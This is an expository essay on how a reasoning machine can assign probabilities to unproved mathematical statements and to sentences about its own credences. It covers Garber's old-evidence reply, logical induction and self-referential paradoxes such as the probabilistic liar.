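The philosopher Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that Einstein did learn something new, that the theory entails the motion. Call the theory H and the motion E, and let X be the sentence "H entails E". Garber allows X to have a credence below 1. He requires coherence only for how "and", "or" and "not" combine sentences, and adds the rule that if H and X are both true, so is E. The robot can then conditionalise on X. Suppose its credence in H is 0.1, and it considers X 60% likely if H is true and 20% likely if H is false. Then P(H and X) is 0.06, P(X) is 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24, and learning X raises the credence in H to 0.06/0.24 = 0.25.

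The result depends on the 60% and the 20%, which the axioms do not supply. If the robot considered X equally likely whether or not H is true, learning X would leave the probability of H at 0.1. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, proposed more general solutions, which also cover theories that explain the evidence without entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these solutions are either unsound or insufficiently motivated. Fleisher, in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, instead treats a person's beliefs as divided into fragments. A fact that is certain in one fragment may be uncertain in another, where it can still support a theory.

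Under Garber's reply, a machine can be coherent without being omniscient, as long as it treats entailments as separate sentences. But it then needs a starting credence for every entailment it might discover, and its designers need a rule for choosing those credences.

### A robot with limited deduction

One simple rule extends Jaynes's robot. The robot treats every sentence as a sealed box that is either true or false, gives each a credence of 1/2, and assumes that they are all independent. It then proves what theorems it can in the time available and discards the combinations of truth values that the theorems rule out. For two sentences A and B, a proof that A implies B has this effect:

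| A | B | Credence before the proof | Credence after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 0 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| false | false | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The robot conditionalises on "A implies B" by removing the second row and dividing its credence equally among the other three. Its credence in A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because A can now be true only if B is also true, and its credence in B rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

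Suppose the robot has ten seconds to name the last digit of the trillionth prime number, and wins a prize if it is right. The answer is 3, but the robot can't calculate it in that time. It starts with a credence of 1/2 in each of the ten digits, which is incoherent to anyone who knows that a number has only one last digit. After it proves that exactly one of the digits is correct, its credence in each is 1/10. After it also proves that a large prime cannot end in 5 or an even digit, its credence is 1/4 in each of 1, 3, 7 and 9. The controller can then make a reasonable guess, or a worse but still usable one if time runs out earlier.

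The path to a sensible answer can be uneven. Take three sentences, A, B and C, of which exactly one is true, and suppose that the robot proves this in four steps:

1. At least one of them is true. The credence in A rises from 1/2 to 4/7.
2. A and B are not both true. It falls to 2/5.
3. A and C are not both true. It falls to 1/4.
4. B and C are not both true. It rises to 1/3.

The last theorem changes the robot's credence in A even though it does not mention A, so the robot has to keep track of which sentences its earlier theorems have connected. If A is the true sentence, the second and third theorems made the robot's credences less accurate.

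General claims are a more serious problem. Let G be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The robot quickly proves that G implies "4 is the sum of two primes", and the odds of G fall from 1:1 to 1:2, just as A fell in the table. Each time the robot proves that G implies another independent instance, the odds halve again. After ten instances the odds are 1:1,024 and the credence is below 0.001. If the robot then verifies an instance, the odds double, which only cancels the earlier halving. Verifying all ten returns the credence to 1/2. Proving that an instance follows from a general claim is usually much easier than verifying the instance, so the robot's credence in G will sink towards 0 even if G is true. Mathematicians, however, treat verified instances as some support for a conjecture.

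Someone who chooses which theorems the robot sees can also control its credences. "A implies (A or B)" is a trivial theorem, but the robot has so far treated "A or B" as a single unit with no internal structure, so learning the theorem halves the odds of A. Twenty such theorems, each with a different B, would reduce the credence in A from 1/2 to about one in a million. "(A and B) implies A" doubles the odds, so forty of those would then raise the credence to within about a millionth of 1. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* calls such a robot trollable and adds that it cannot learn from the experience, because it regards each run of theorems as an extraordinary coincidence and does not expect the next one.

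### The two-update problem

The alternative is to take logic into account when defining the credences. For example, the machine could go through all sentences in a fixed order. If the axioms and its earlier choices settle a sentence, it assigns the truth value they require. Otherwise, it tosses a fair coin to choose one. The credence in a sentence is the probability that this procedure makes it true.

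With no axioms connecting A and B, each again has a credence of 1/2. Suppose the machine then learns that A implies B. If it conditionalises, its credences in A and B become 1/3 and 2/3, as in the table. If it instead adds "A implies B" to the axioms and runs the procedure again, the first coin makes A true half the time, and B must then be true. When A is false, a second coin decides B. The credences are now 1/2 and 3/4, even though the machine learned the same fact in both cases.

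The researcher Abram Demski called this the two-update problem, after finding it in every method of this kind that he and a colleague had devised. It also arises when the axioms stay the same. No program can always tell whether the axioms settle a sentence, so a real machine has to toss a coin for every sentence it has not yet proved or disproved. Whenever it finds a proof, it improves its approximation by running the procedure again with the theorem included. This second kind of update generally differs from conditionalising on the theorem. Designers could make the two updates agree, at least for finitely many axioms, by defining the credences under a set of axioms as the axiom-free credences conditional on those axioms. But the machine would still have to approximate those credences, and the same difference would reappear each time it found a proof.

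A machine that does not conditionalise on proofs is open to a Dutch book spread over two days. Suppose the coin-tossing machine will find out tomorrow whether A implies B, to which it now gives a credence of 3/4. Today a bookmaker pays it $2 for a ticket worth $6 if A is true, with the sale cancelled if A turns out not to imply B. This is fair, because the machine's credence in A given the implication is 1/3. The machine also pays 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A implies B, which is fair too. If the implication is proved tomorrow, the machine's credence in A will be 1/2, so it will buy the first ticket back for $3. It loses $1 on that ticket and gains 25 cents on the other, a net loss of 75 cents. If the implication is disproved, the first sale is cancelled and the second ticket is worthless, so the machine again loses 75 cents.

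### The paradox of ignorance

The computer scientist Paul Christiano described a case in which the two-update problem makes extra computing power look like a disadvantage. Two machines use the same axioms and define their credences the same way, but one is much faster. Both evaluate a general claim G that is true but cannot be proved from the axioms. Each has a device that can check any instance of G, but takes longer for larger numbers.

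Suppose both machines use the coin-tossing procedure, and G comes before its instances in the order. The slow machine has proved nothing yet, so it asks the device about the first ten instances and learns that all are true. If G is true, this result was certain. If G is false, it had a probability of 1/1,024, since the machine would have tossed a coin for each instance. Conditionalising raises the machine's credence in G from 1/2 to about 0.999.

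The fast machine proved these ten instances long ago and added them to its axioms. When it runs the procedure again, the first coin still decides G, so its credence in G is 1/2. The device's reports can't change this, because the instances already have credence 1. The fast machine can learn about G only when the device checks larger numbers. A credence of 0.999 after ten instances is too high, but it is still strange that the machine with more knowledge has less credence in a true claim.

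The paradox would disappear if proving an instance raised the credence in G exactly as much as observing it. Christiano suggested this as a possible solution, though it is hard to achieve. The obvious method is to start with credences assigned without regard to logic and conditionalise on each theorem. Starting with independent credences of 1/2 gives the limited-deduction robot, whose credences never settle at an intermediate value because new theorems keep doubling or halving the odds.

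Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction is a more sophisticated starting point. It considers every program that could have produced a sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. Here the sequence would be a list of truth values for all sentences. But no program can list consistent truth values for every sentence of arithmetic, and a program that uses random coin tosses succeeds with probability 0. The consistent lists therefore have a total credence of 0, and conditionalising on consistency gives 0/0, as it did for the spinner. Programs could produce consistent lists if they had an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will halt, but no real computer could calculate or even approximate the resulting credences.

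In 2018 the mathematician Sam Eisenstat found a method that does conditionalise on proofs and resists manipulation. In his model, theorems arrive one at a time, drawn at random from a fixed distribution but never contradicting earlier ones. The machine conditionalises on the fact that a particular sentence arrived next, not only on its truth. Any sentence that remains possible has some chance of arriving next, so nobody can drive the machine's credence in it to zero by selecting theorems. Designers do something similar when they make a machine with unreliable gauges conditionalise on "the sensor reported E".

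*Is logic epistemically appropriate?* also considers the radical option of giving up beliefs about such expressive logics and using only models that a machine can fully compute. But this might not help, because a machine can conditionalise within the limited set of models it compares, but adding a model it has just thought of is not conditionalisation either.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues drop the requirement that each revision be a conditionalisation, and start from a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. Their machine must avoid unlimited losses to any betting strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently, but it need not be safe from every bookmaker who knows more logic than it does. Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the resulting theory as one way to assign something like probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

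The theory describes credences as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the machine sets a price from $0 to $1 for each share, and it must buy and sell at that price. A price of 30 cents is a credence of 0.3. A theorem prover also adds theorems to a list over time. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

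A trader is a program that decides how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day. It must be efficient in the usual sense of running in polynomial time, so the time it takes to choose its strategy for day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so that a very small change in price causes only a small change in the order.

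To measure a trader's success, consider every way of assigning true or false to all sentences that fits the published theorems and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each such assignment is a possible world, as far as the published theorems show. In a world w, the value of a trader's holdings on day n, including cash, is

V(n, w) = the sum, over all its trades up to day n, of (shares bought) × (value of the share in w − price paid)

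Selling counts as buying a negative number of shares. A trader exploits the market if V, taken over all days and all worlds that are possible on those days, is bounded below but not above, so the trader can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. The prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits them.

Traders can profit even from sentences that the theorem prover will never settle. Suppose that "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B can be proved or disproved. If shares in A cost 20 cents and shares in B cost 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of A and B is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stayed that low, the trader could repeat the purchase forever. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that valuing shares this way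 distinguishes the theory from a simple prediction market. If shares paid only when someone proved a sentence, their prices would predict whether it is provable, and shares in an unprovable sentence and its unprovable negation would both be worthless. Valuing shares by possible worlds allows the two prices to add up to $1.

### What the absence of exploitation guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors behave well by describing, for each kind of bad behaviour, a trader who would exploit it. If the price of a share kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain more than 20 cents each time. So the price of every sentence must converge. If the price of a theorem stayed at 90 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day after the proof appeared and gain 10 cents each time. Similar arguments show that the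 limiting prices obey all the probability axioms.

More surprisingly, the machine also learns to predict what will be proved before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes enormously long to run, and the axioms do not prove the general statement that these are its only outputs. For each input n, running the program would still prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2. These claims are quick to write down, and a logical inductor's credence on day n in the nth claim approaches 1 as n grows, however long the program would take to confirm it. Otherwise, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying the underpriced shares and waiting for the proofs. For the same reason, the inductor's credences in the three possible outputs come to sum to about 1, even before it can identify the correct one.

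The digits of π show what happens when there is no such pattern. Let the nth sentence state that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the positions of the digits grow so quickly with n that the machine cannot calculate the nth of these digits by day n. Suppose also that no efficient trading strategy can pick out a group of these digits in which 7 is more or less common than one in ten. Then the machine's credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows. If the price were below 8 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy at those times. About a tenth of the shares would pay $1, for an average profit of at least 2 cents a share. The trader has to limit its purchases until earlier digits have been calculated, so that it never has much money at stake. When the theorem prover settles a digit, the price of the sentence about it moves towards 0 or 1.

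### How the machine finds its prices

The algorithm has to set prices that no efficient trader can exploit, without knowing in advance which traders will be good. It starts with a computable list that includes every polynomial-time trader and combines the traders on it into a single trading firm. The firm runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget, and scales down the trader's orders whenever it might lose more than that budget. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^−(k+b), which keeps the firm's total possible loss finite. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too, because its share of that trader's profits would grow without limit and eventually exceed all the other losses.

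The machine then looks for prices at which the firm cannot profit. Suppose there is only one sentence, with price p, and the firm has two traders. One orders 0.8 − p shares and the other orders 3 × (0.4 − p), where a negative order is a sale. The total order is 2 − 4p, which is zero when p is 0.5. At that price the first trader buys 0.3 of a share from the second, so the machine neither gains nor loses.

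With many sentences, the prices affect each other, because a trader's order for one share may depend on the price of another. A rule can adjust the prices by adding the firm's order for each sentence to its price, then replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. The rule is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it must leave at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, any share the firm wants to buy must already cost $1, because the rule would otherwise have raised its price. Similarly, any share it wants to sell must cost $0. Since a share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0, the firm cannot make a profit in any world.

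The exact fixed point might involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n. These gains total less than $1 over all time, so the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader. The argument requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader who bought a whole share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price could leave the market with no stable price. Continuity later also allows the machine to give stable credences to paradoxical sentences about its own prices.

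### The limits of logical induction

The guarantees concern only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, even if every price is set to 0 on day 23. A machine that runs for a thousand days and then stops could therefore have absurd credences throughout without violating the criterion. There is also no general way to calculate how long one must wait for a theorem's price to get close to $1. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any price below $1, and calculate a day after which the sentence would stay above that price if it were a theorem. One could use that program to decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

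The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It searches through possible prices by brute force and runs an ever-growing collection of traders, most of them useless. It cannot concentrate on the question that matters for a decision, such as the last digit of the trillionth prime. "Logical Induction" compares it to Solomonoff's method, which is also impractical but inspired practical ways of combining predictions. The paper leaves open whether a small collection of fast traders, with approximate prices, would work well in a limited field.

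Some of the earlier difficulties remain in a milder form. A logical inductor's credence in a general claim that is true but unprovable converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. This is better than the limited-deduction robot's credence, which falls towards 0, but verifying every instance would still not make the machine certain. No computable method whose credences are coherent in the limit can always reach certainty in such cases. Logical inductors also make better use of old evidence as they discover new patterns in it. However, they find new theories only by trying every efficient way of detecting a pattern, which explains little about how a scientist like Einstein arrives at one.

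How to reason from impossible suppositions is another open question. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves, a kind of curve important in number theory, without a property called modularity. Now that the theorem has been proved, every statement follows in classical logic from the supposition that it is false. A logical inductor probably has sensible credences about what would follow from such a supposition before it sees the proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this.

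A logical inductor need not conditionalise when a proof arrives. It calculates new prices from the longer list of theorems and the larger trading firm, and the new price of H need not equal yesterday's P(H and T) divided by yesterday's P(T). That ratio may not even be a valid probability. Before the machine has learned that "H and T" cannot be more probable than T, it might price "H and T" at 12 cents and T at 1 cent, which would make the conditional credence 1,200%.

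Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap conditional credences at 1. They then prove that conditionalising a logical inductor's prices on the same new axiom every day produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. Adding the axiom first and running the algorithm from the beginning also produces one. So Demski's two updates lead to credences with the same long-run guarantees, but the credences can differ on any given day, and they can differ forever for sentences that the axioms never settle.

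## Sentences about the machine's own probabilities

A proof can change a machine's credence in a theorem, but that change does not affect whether the theorem is true. However, some sentences about the machine's own credences are true or false depending on how much credence the machine gives them. The best-known example is the probabilistic liar. Let G be the sentence "the machine's credence in G is below 0.5". G is true if the machine's credence in it is 0.3, and false if it is 0.8.

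Unlike the ordinary liar sentence, G has a consistent truth value as soon as the machine has a credence in it. An observer who can read the machine's memory can know with certainty whether G is true, and only the machine has difficulty forming an opinion about it.

The diagonal trick produces G in any language that can express arithmetic and the machine's credences. In *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore describes how such sentences could also arise in ordinary life. In one of her examples, adapted from Hilary Greaves, Alice's insecure boss promotes only people who seem to lack confidence. Alice cannot hide how confident she is, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5. In another, a candidate called Smith announces that he does not have high credence in anything the next prime minister says that day.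 If Smith wins the election, his statement also applies to itself. The wording does not show this, so a designer could not screen out such sentences just by reading them.

### Coherence and self-knowledge

Introspection, in the sense that matters here, means being certain of what one's own credences are. It should be easy for a program, which can look up the stored number. But a coherent machine cannot do it for G. Since G is provably equivalent to "my credence in G is below 0.5", a coherent machine that knows its arithmetic gives the two sentences equal credence. Then:

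1. Suppose its credence in G is below 0.5. By introspection, it is certain of this. But this is equivalent to G, so its credence in G must be 1.
2. Suppose its credence in G is 0.5 or more. By introspection, it is certain of this. But this is equivalent to "not G", so its credence in "not G" must be 1 and its credence in G must be 0.

Every number from 0 to 1 falls under one of the two suppositions, and each supposition leads to a contradiction. The argument works even if the machine isn't certain of its credences. It only needs to be more than 50% confident about which side of 0.5 its credence in G is on. The first step then gives a credence in G above 0.5 and the second gives one below 0.5, so each supposition is still contradicted.

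The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga drew a different lesson from cases like Alice's, arguing that a rational person should never come to believe that the promotion depends on her credence in this way, however good the evidence seems. Campbell-Moore points out that this response cannot be used for G, because the equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic.

### Updating that never settles

Suppose the machine checks its memory, works out whether G is true, and updates. If it starts with a credence of 0.3, it finds that G is true and moves to 1. It then finds that G is false and moves to 0, which makes G true again, and the cycle repeats forever. Each update is a sensible response to the facts at that moment, but it also changes whether G is true.

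Updating more cautiously reduces the swings but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the machine sets its credence to the fraction of its checks so far on which G was true. Starting again from 0.3, its credences are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 0.5. Campbell-Moore studies rules of this kind, extending work by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. Their advantage is that the limiting credences can be coherent. But if the machine's credence is exactly 0.5, G is false, and a machine that knows this should lower its credence to 0. In Campbell-Moore's theory, the limit therefore starts another round of revisions, and it is hard to single out any stage as the correct one.

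### Self-fulfilling sentences

Reversing the threshold gives a sentence with too many stable credences. Campbell-Moore adapts an example from the philosopher Jennifer Carr, in which a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at least 0.5. Certainty of success and certainty of failure are both coherent, and either would turn out to be correct. An introspective machine with a credence of 0.7 could work out that it would succeed, and would move to 1. From 0.3 it would move to 0. Its final opinion would depend on where it started, and no further evidence would show that the other opinion was better.

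Credences can also affect chances more gradually. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, describes a climber who must jump across a chasm and whose chance of success is equal to his credence that he will succeed. In Greaves's original promotion case, Alice's chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence. Writing x for the credence, the four cases compare as follows:

| How the credence affects the facts | Credences that fit the facts they produce |
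|---|---|
| Handstand: true exactly if x is at least 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| Chasm: the chance is x | every number from 0 to 1 |
| Gradual promotion: the chance is 1 − x | only 0.5 |
| G: true exactly if x is below 0.5 | none |

The last two rows differ because G jumps. As Alice's credence rises from 0 to 1, her chance of promotion falls smoothly from 1 to 0, so the two must be equal somewhere. G switches from true to false at 0.5 without taking any value in between. Logical induction relies on a similar continuity in its traders' orders.

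### Caie's case for incoherence

In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie used sentences like G to argue that rationality can require incoherent credences. He gave two arguments, and the simpler one starts from the conflict with introspection. As Bowen reconstructs it, it has three premises:

- G is equivalent to the claim that the agent's credence in G is below 0.5.
- A rational agent can at least possibly be confident about which side of 0.5 its credence in G is on.
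- No coherent agent can be confident and correct about this.

It follows that a rational agent can be incoherent. Caie defends the second premise by saying it is implausible that rationality requires poor access to one's own beliefs. Bowen finds the alternative just as implausible, since an introspective agent with a single credence for each sentence would have credence of at least 0.5 in G and more than 0.5 in "not G".

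Caie's other argument turns a well-known defence of the probability axioms against them. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued for the axioms from accuracy, without mentioning bets. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error. The error of a credence x is (1 − x)² if the sentence is true and x² if it is false, and the machine's total error is the sum over the sentences in question. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones have a lower total error whatever the facts are. Caie's argument, spelled out for squared error, is this:

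1. A rational machine has credences that are as accurate as possible.
2. Squared error is a suitable measure of inaccuracy.
3. We should measure the error of any credences in the situation that would exist if the machine had those credences.
4. Measured this way, the most accurate credences in G and "not G" are incoherent.

The fourth premise follows from a calculation. Let x be the credence in G and y the credence in "not G". If x is below 0.5, G is true and the error is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 0.25, even when y is 0. If x is 0.5 or more, G is false and the error is x² + (1 − y)², which is smallest when x is 0.5 and y is 1, where it equals 0.25. The best credences are therefore 0.5 in G and 1 in "not G", which add up to 1.5.

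A coherent machine must set y to 1 − x. Its error is then 2(1 − x)² if x is below 0.5 and 2x² otherwise. The error is lowest when the machine has a credence of 0.5 in each sentence. That minimum is 0.5, twice the error of the best incoherent pair of credences.

Joyce's result still holds, but under Caie's third premise the machine cannot use it. Compare Caie's pair, (0.5, 1), with the coherent pair (0.25, 0.75). If G is true, their errors are 1.25 and 1.125. If G is false, they are 0.25 and 0.125. The coherent pair has the smaller error in both cases, provided that switching to it does not change whether G is true. But switching would make G true, and the machine's error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125.

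Caie made a related criticism of another argument for the axioms, Bas van Fraassen's calibration argument. Credences are calibrated, roughly, if they match how often claims of the relevant type are true (Mahtani 2014, *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*).

### What Caie's accuracy test would require

Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's accuracy test would require much more than occasional incoherence. Let H be the sentence "my credence in H is at most 0.5". The most accurate credence in H is 0.5, which makes H true and gives a squared error of 0.25. The machine would then have a credence of only 0.5 in a true statement about its own credence. Caie's two arguments therefore conflict, because the accuracy argument sometimes rules out the introspection that the first argument was meant to protect.

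The test can also require different credences in logically equivalent sentences. If the machine considers only G and "G and G", it does best with a credence of 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. The test also doesn't justify keeping credences between 0 and 1. A sentence could be true exactly when the machine's credence in it is above −0.25 and below 0.5. If negative credences are allowed, the most accurate credence in that sentence is −0.25, with an error of 0.0625.

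The verdict also depends on how one measures error. Campbell-Moore constructs a sentence for which squared error favours a credence of 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation, while the absolute difference between credence and truth favours 0.5 and 0. She shows that similar disagreements arise for most pairs of measures. Defenders of the test would therefore need to explain which measure is right.

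A case from Greaves suggests that premise 3 is at fault. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If Emily is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. If she is certain that the first child is not there, all ten will come out. If she believes what she sees, the best she can do is have a credence of 0.5 for each of the ten, with a total error of 2.5. If she could make herself deny what she sees, she could be certain about the other ten and have a total error of only 1. Under premise 3, she should therefore ignore clear evidence because doing so makes the other ten children easier to predict.

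Campbell-Moore agrees with Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, who distinguish the accuracy of a credal state from the accuracy of the act of adopting it. Credences are supposed to fit the world, and they are no better for changing the world to fit them. She proposes that the machine should hold fixed the facts that its current credences determine, and work out which credences would be most accurate given those facts. If Emily currently believes what she sees, then by this test she should continue to do so.

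Under the new test, however, the flipping returns for G. If the machine's credence is 1/3, G is true, so the most accurate credence is 1. But once the machine moves to 1, G is false, so the most accurate credence is 0. Rejecting Caie's test removes his second argument for incoherence, but the machine still has no stable credence in G, and coherence still conflicts with introspection.

### Betting on G

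A bookmaker who can read the machine's credence in G can also make it lose money. If the credence is 0.8, the machine will pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if G is true. G is false at that credence, so the machine loses 80 cents. If the credence is 0.3, G is true, so the bookmaker buys the same ticket from the machine for 30 cents and collects $1. Every credence leads to a sure loss of at least 50 cents on a $1 ticket and so violates the usual rule against Dutch books.

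Caie suggested that a machine in this position should at least minimise its loss. Campbell-Moore examines several ways of making this precise, and thinks the best is to minimise the average loss on single $1 bets. This is mathematically the same as Caie's accuracy test with absolute differences in place of squared ones, so it has the same strange consequences, although for some sentences the recommended credences differ from those under squared error.

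Her own view is that the machine should not use its credence as its betting price here. If its credence in G is 0 and it knows this, it can work out that G is true, and it should be willing to pay up to $1 for the ticket. If its credence is 0.8, it should pay nothing. The bookmaker then can't make a sure profit. Anyone who defines credences as betting prices can't adopt this proposal, but it suits a machine in which separate parts of the program handle credences and actions.

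The idea does require changing the utility-maximising controller, which would have to value bets on G using G's truth value at the machine's current credence instead of the credence itself. Campbell-Moore tentatively extends the idea to mixed bets, such as a $1 ticket on "the coin lands heads or G". If the machine's credence in G is at least 0.5, G is false and the ticket is worth as much as a ticket on heads. If the credence is lower, G is true and the ticket is worth the full $1. She does not have a general rule for mixed bets.

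The proposal also doesn't make the machine coherent. If the machine has credence 0 in G and is certain that it does, it has credence 1 in a sentence equivalent to G. If it adopted its betting price as its credence to remove this mismatch, its credence would start flipping again.

### Giving up some self-knowledge

A machine can keep ordinary coherence if it gives up full introspection. G is true exactly when the machine's credence in G is below 0.5, so the machine must be as confident that its credence is below 0.5 as it is in G. If its credence in G is 0.8, it is 80% confident of something false about itself, and if its credence is 0.3, it is 70% confident of something false. The error is smallest when its credence is exactly 0.5, where it is evenly divided about whether its credence is below 0.5.

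This may be a minor limitation. The machine could still be certain that its credence is between 0.49 and 0.51, and Paul Christiano and colleagues have shown that coherence is compatible with approximate self-knowledge. Some philosophers have argued that people who do not know their own beliefs are open to sure losses or incoherence. Roush (2016) replies in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that even gross failures of self-knowledge need not lead to sure loss if the person follows a suitable rule connecting their beliefs with their beliefs about those beliefs.

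Caie would object that this requires a rational agent to be partly ignorant of itself. The objection seems especially strong for a program, since nothing obvious prevents it from reading its own memory. But reading takes time, so the machine learns its credence only afterwards. Suppose G is about the machine's credence at noon, and a minute later the machine reads in its log that this credence was 0.5. It can then conclude that G is false and lower its credence to 0 without paradox, because the change doesn't affect its credence at noon. A coherent machine still cannot have exact and certain knowledge of its credence in G while it has that credence.

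### Using a range of credences

Another possibility is to let a credence be a range instead of a single number. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) adapts a theory of truth that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1975. Kripke first assigns truth values to sentences that do not mention truth, then to sentences about the truth of those, and so on. The liar sentence never gets a truth value, because its value depends only on itself. In Campbell-Moore's version, G never gets one either, and the machine's credence in it can be given only as a range from 0 to 1.

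A modified form of introspection still holds. It requires the machine to be certain about its credence only when a statement of that credence is true under the theory. Neither "my credence in G is below 0.5" nor its denial is true under the theory, so the principle requires nothing in this case. The drawback is that the machine's credences no longer satisfy all the standard axioms. In particular, "A or not A" need not have credence 1.

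A second version in her thesis avoids this problem by representing the machine's state as a set of coherent credence assignments. For example, the set can have one assignment that gives G credence 0 and another that gives it credence 1. If the first described the machine, G would be true and the best credence would be 1. If the second did, G would be false and the best credence would be 0. Updating therefore swaps the two assignments but leaves the set unchanged. Every assignment in the set gives "G or not G" a credence of 1.

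Either version makes the controller's job harder. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if G is true. If the probability of G is given as a range from 0 to 1, the expected profit from buying the ticket is anywhere from −40 to 60 cents. The rule "maximise expected utility" then no longer determines whether to buy it, so the designer has to add another rule, such as assuming the worst.

### Suspending judgement

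Bowen argues that the right attitude to G is to suspend judgement, which she also represents by a range. The range must start below 0.5 and end above it, and it should not be very narrow, so 0.2 to 0.7 would do. A credence of exactly 0.5 is a definite opinion that G is as likely as not, whereas a machine that suspends judgement has no opinion on whether G is more likely than its denial, less likely, or equally likely. Bowen doesn't insist on the full range from 0 to 1, partly because an agent that starts with it may be unable to learn from later evidence.

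The derivation of the conflict assumed that the machine has a single credence in G, so it does not apply to a machine that suspends judgement and has only a range of credences. It is unclear whether G is true for such a machine. If "my credence in G is below 0.5" requires a single credence below 0.5, the machine can conclude that G is false. Bowen suggests instead that G is neither true nor false in this situation.

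Even if that answer works for G, it fails for other sentences, such as "every credence in my range for this sentence is below 0.5". If the machine suspends judgement, its range extends above 0.5, so the sentence is false. The machine can infer this and should then lower the whole range below 0.5, but that makes the sentence true. Philosophers call this a revenge problem, and most solutions to the ordinary liar paradox face one too.

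Bowen replies that it should be indeterminate which range the machine has for the new sentence. This reply leads to another sentence about the indeterminate attitude, which needs a further level of indeterminacy, and so on without end. She accepts the series and argues that the same kind of reply works at each level. This may be plausible for human attitudes, which are often vague. It is harder to apply to a program that stores the two ends of a range as numbers, because the program's designer can always look them up.

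### Changing the logic

The derivation also assumes that the machine's credence in G either is below 0.5 or is not. Some philosophers respond to the ordinary liar paradox by rejecting the principle that, for every sentence, either it or its denial is true. Caie (2011) argues in *Paradox and Belief* that anyone who gives up classical logic for the liar should also allow it to fail for statements about beliefs and credences. His reason is that, other things being equal, we should prefer the description of an agent's mind that makes the agent most rational. If classical logic can fail, a description on which it fails may let a rational agent satisfy principles that would otherwise conflict.

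Caie thinks this fits best with views on which a belief state as a whole rules possibilities in or out, and individual beliefs need not be separate items in the mind. A machine that stores one number for each sentence does not fit those views. One could still change the logic it uses to reason about itself, but an engineer reading its memory would have no reason to doubt that the stored number is either below 0.5 or not. Changing the logic also means giving up familiar inferences, just as Belnap's computer could no longer use disjunctive syllogism.

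### Schechter's paradox

The conflict over G depends on knowing which side of an exact threshold a credence is on. In *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Schechter derives a contradiction from a much weaker requirement, that a rational reasoner give no credence to any claim of the form "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". It would be odd, for example, to take seriously the possibility that it is raining and that one should be completely certain it is not.

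This is a very weak case of deferring to rational credence as one would to an expert. The stronger version requires one's credence in A to be r on the supposition that the rational credence in A is r. Many philosophers reject it, partly because learning what one's credence should have been is new evidence, which may move the credence away from r. That objection does not apply when r is 0, because conditionalisation can never raise a credence of 0.

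Let Z be the sentence "the rational credence in Z is 0". Then:

1. By the principle, the rational credence in "Z, and the rational credence in Z is 0" is 0.
2. The second half of that sentence is equivalent to Z, so the rational credence in "Z and Z" is 0.
3. "Z and Z" is equivalent to Z, so the rational credence in Z is 0.
4. But this is just what Z states, so we have proved Z.
5. The rational credence in something we have proved is not 0, which contradicts step 3.

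Apart from the principle itself, the argument assumes only that equivalent sentences either both have credence 0 or both don't, that a proved sentence has credence above 0, and that two simple facts about "and" hold. It doesn't assume that Z is either true or false, reason by cases, or use any rule about negation, so many of the usual ways of changing the logic do not block it.

Schechter describes five responses, each with drawbacks. One can reject the principle, but it is hard to see what kind of deference to rational credence would then remain. Claire Field gives this option some support in *Embracing Incoherence*, where she argues that rationality sometimes requires a mismatch between one's beliefs about what one ought to believe and one's other beliefs. One can also restrict the principle to sentences that have rational credences and deny that Z has one, but Z seems perfectly meaningful.

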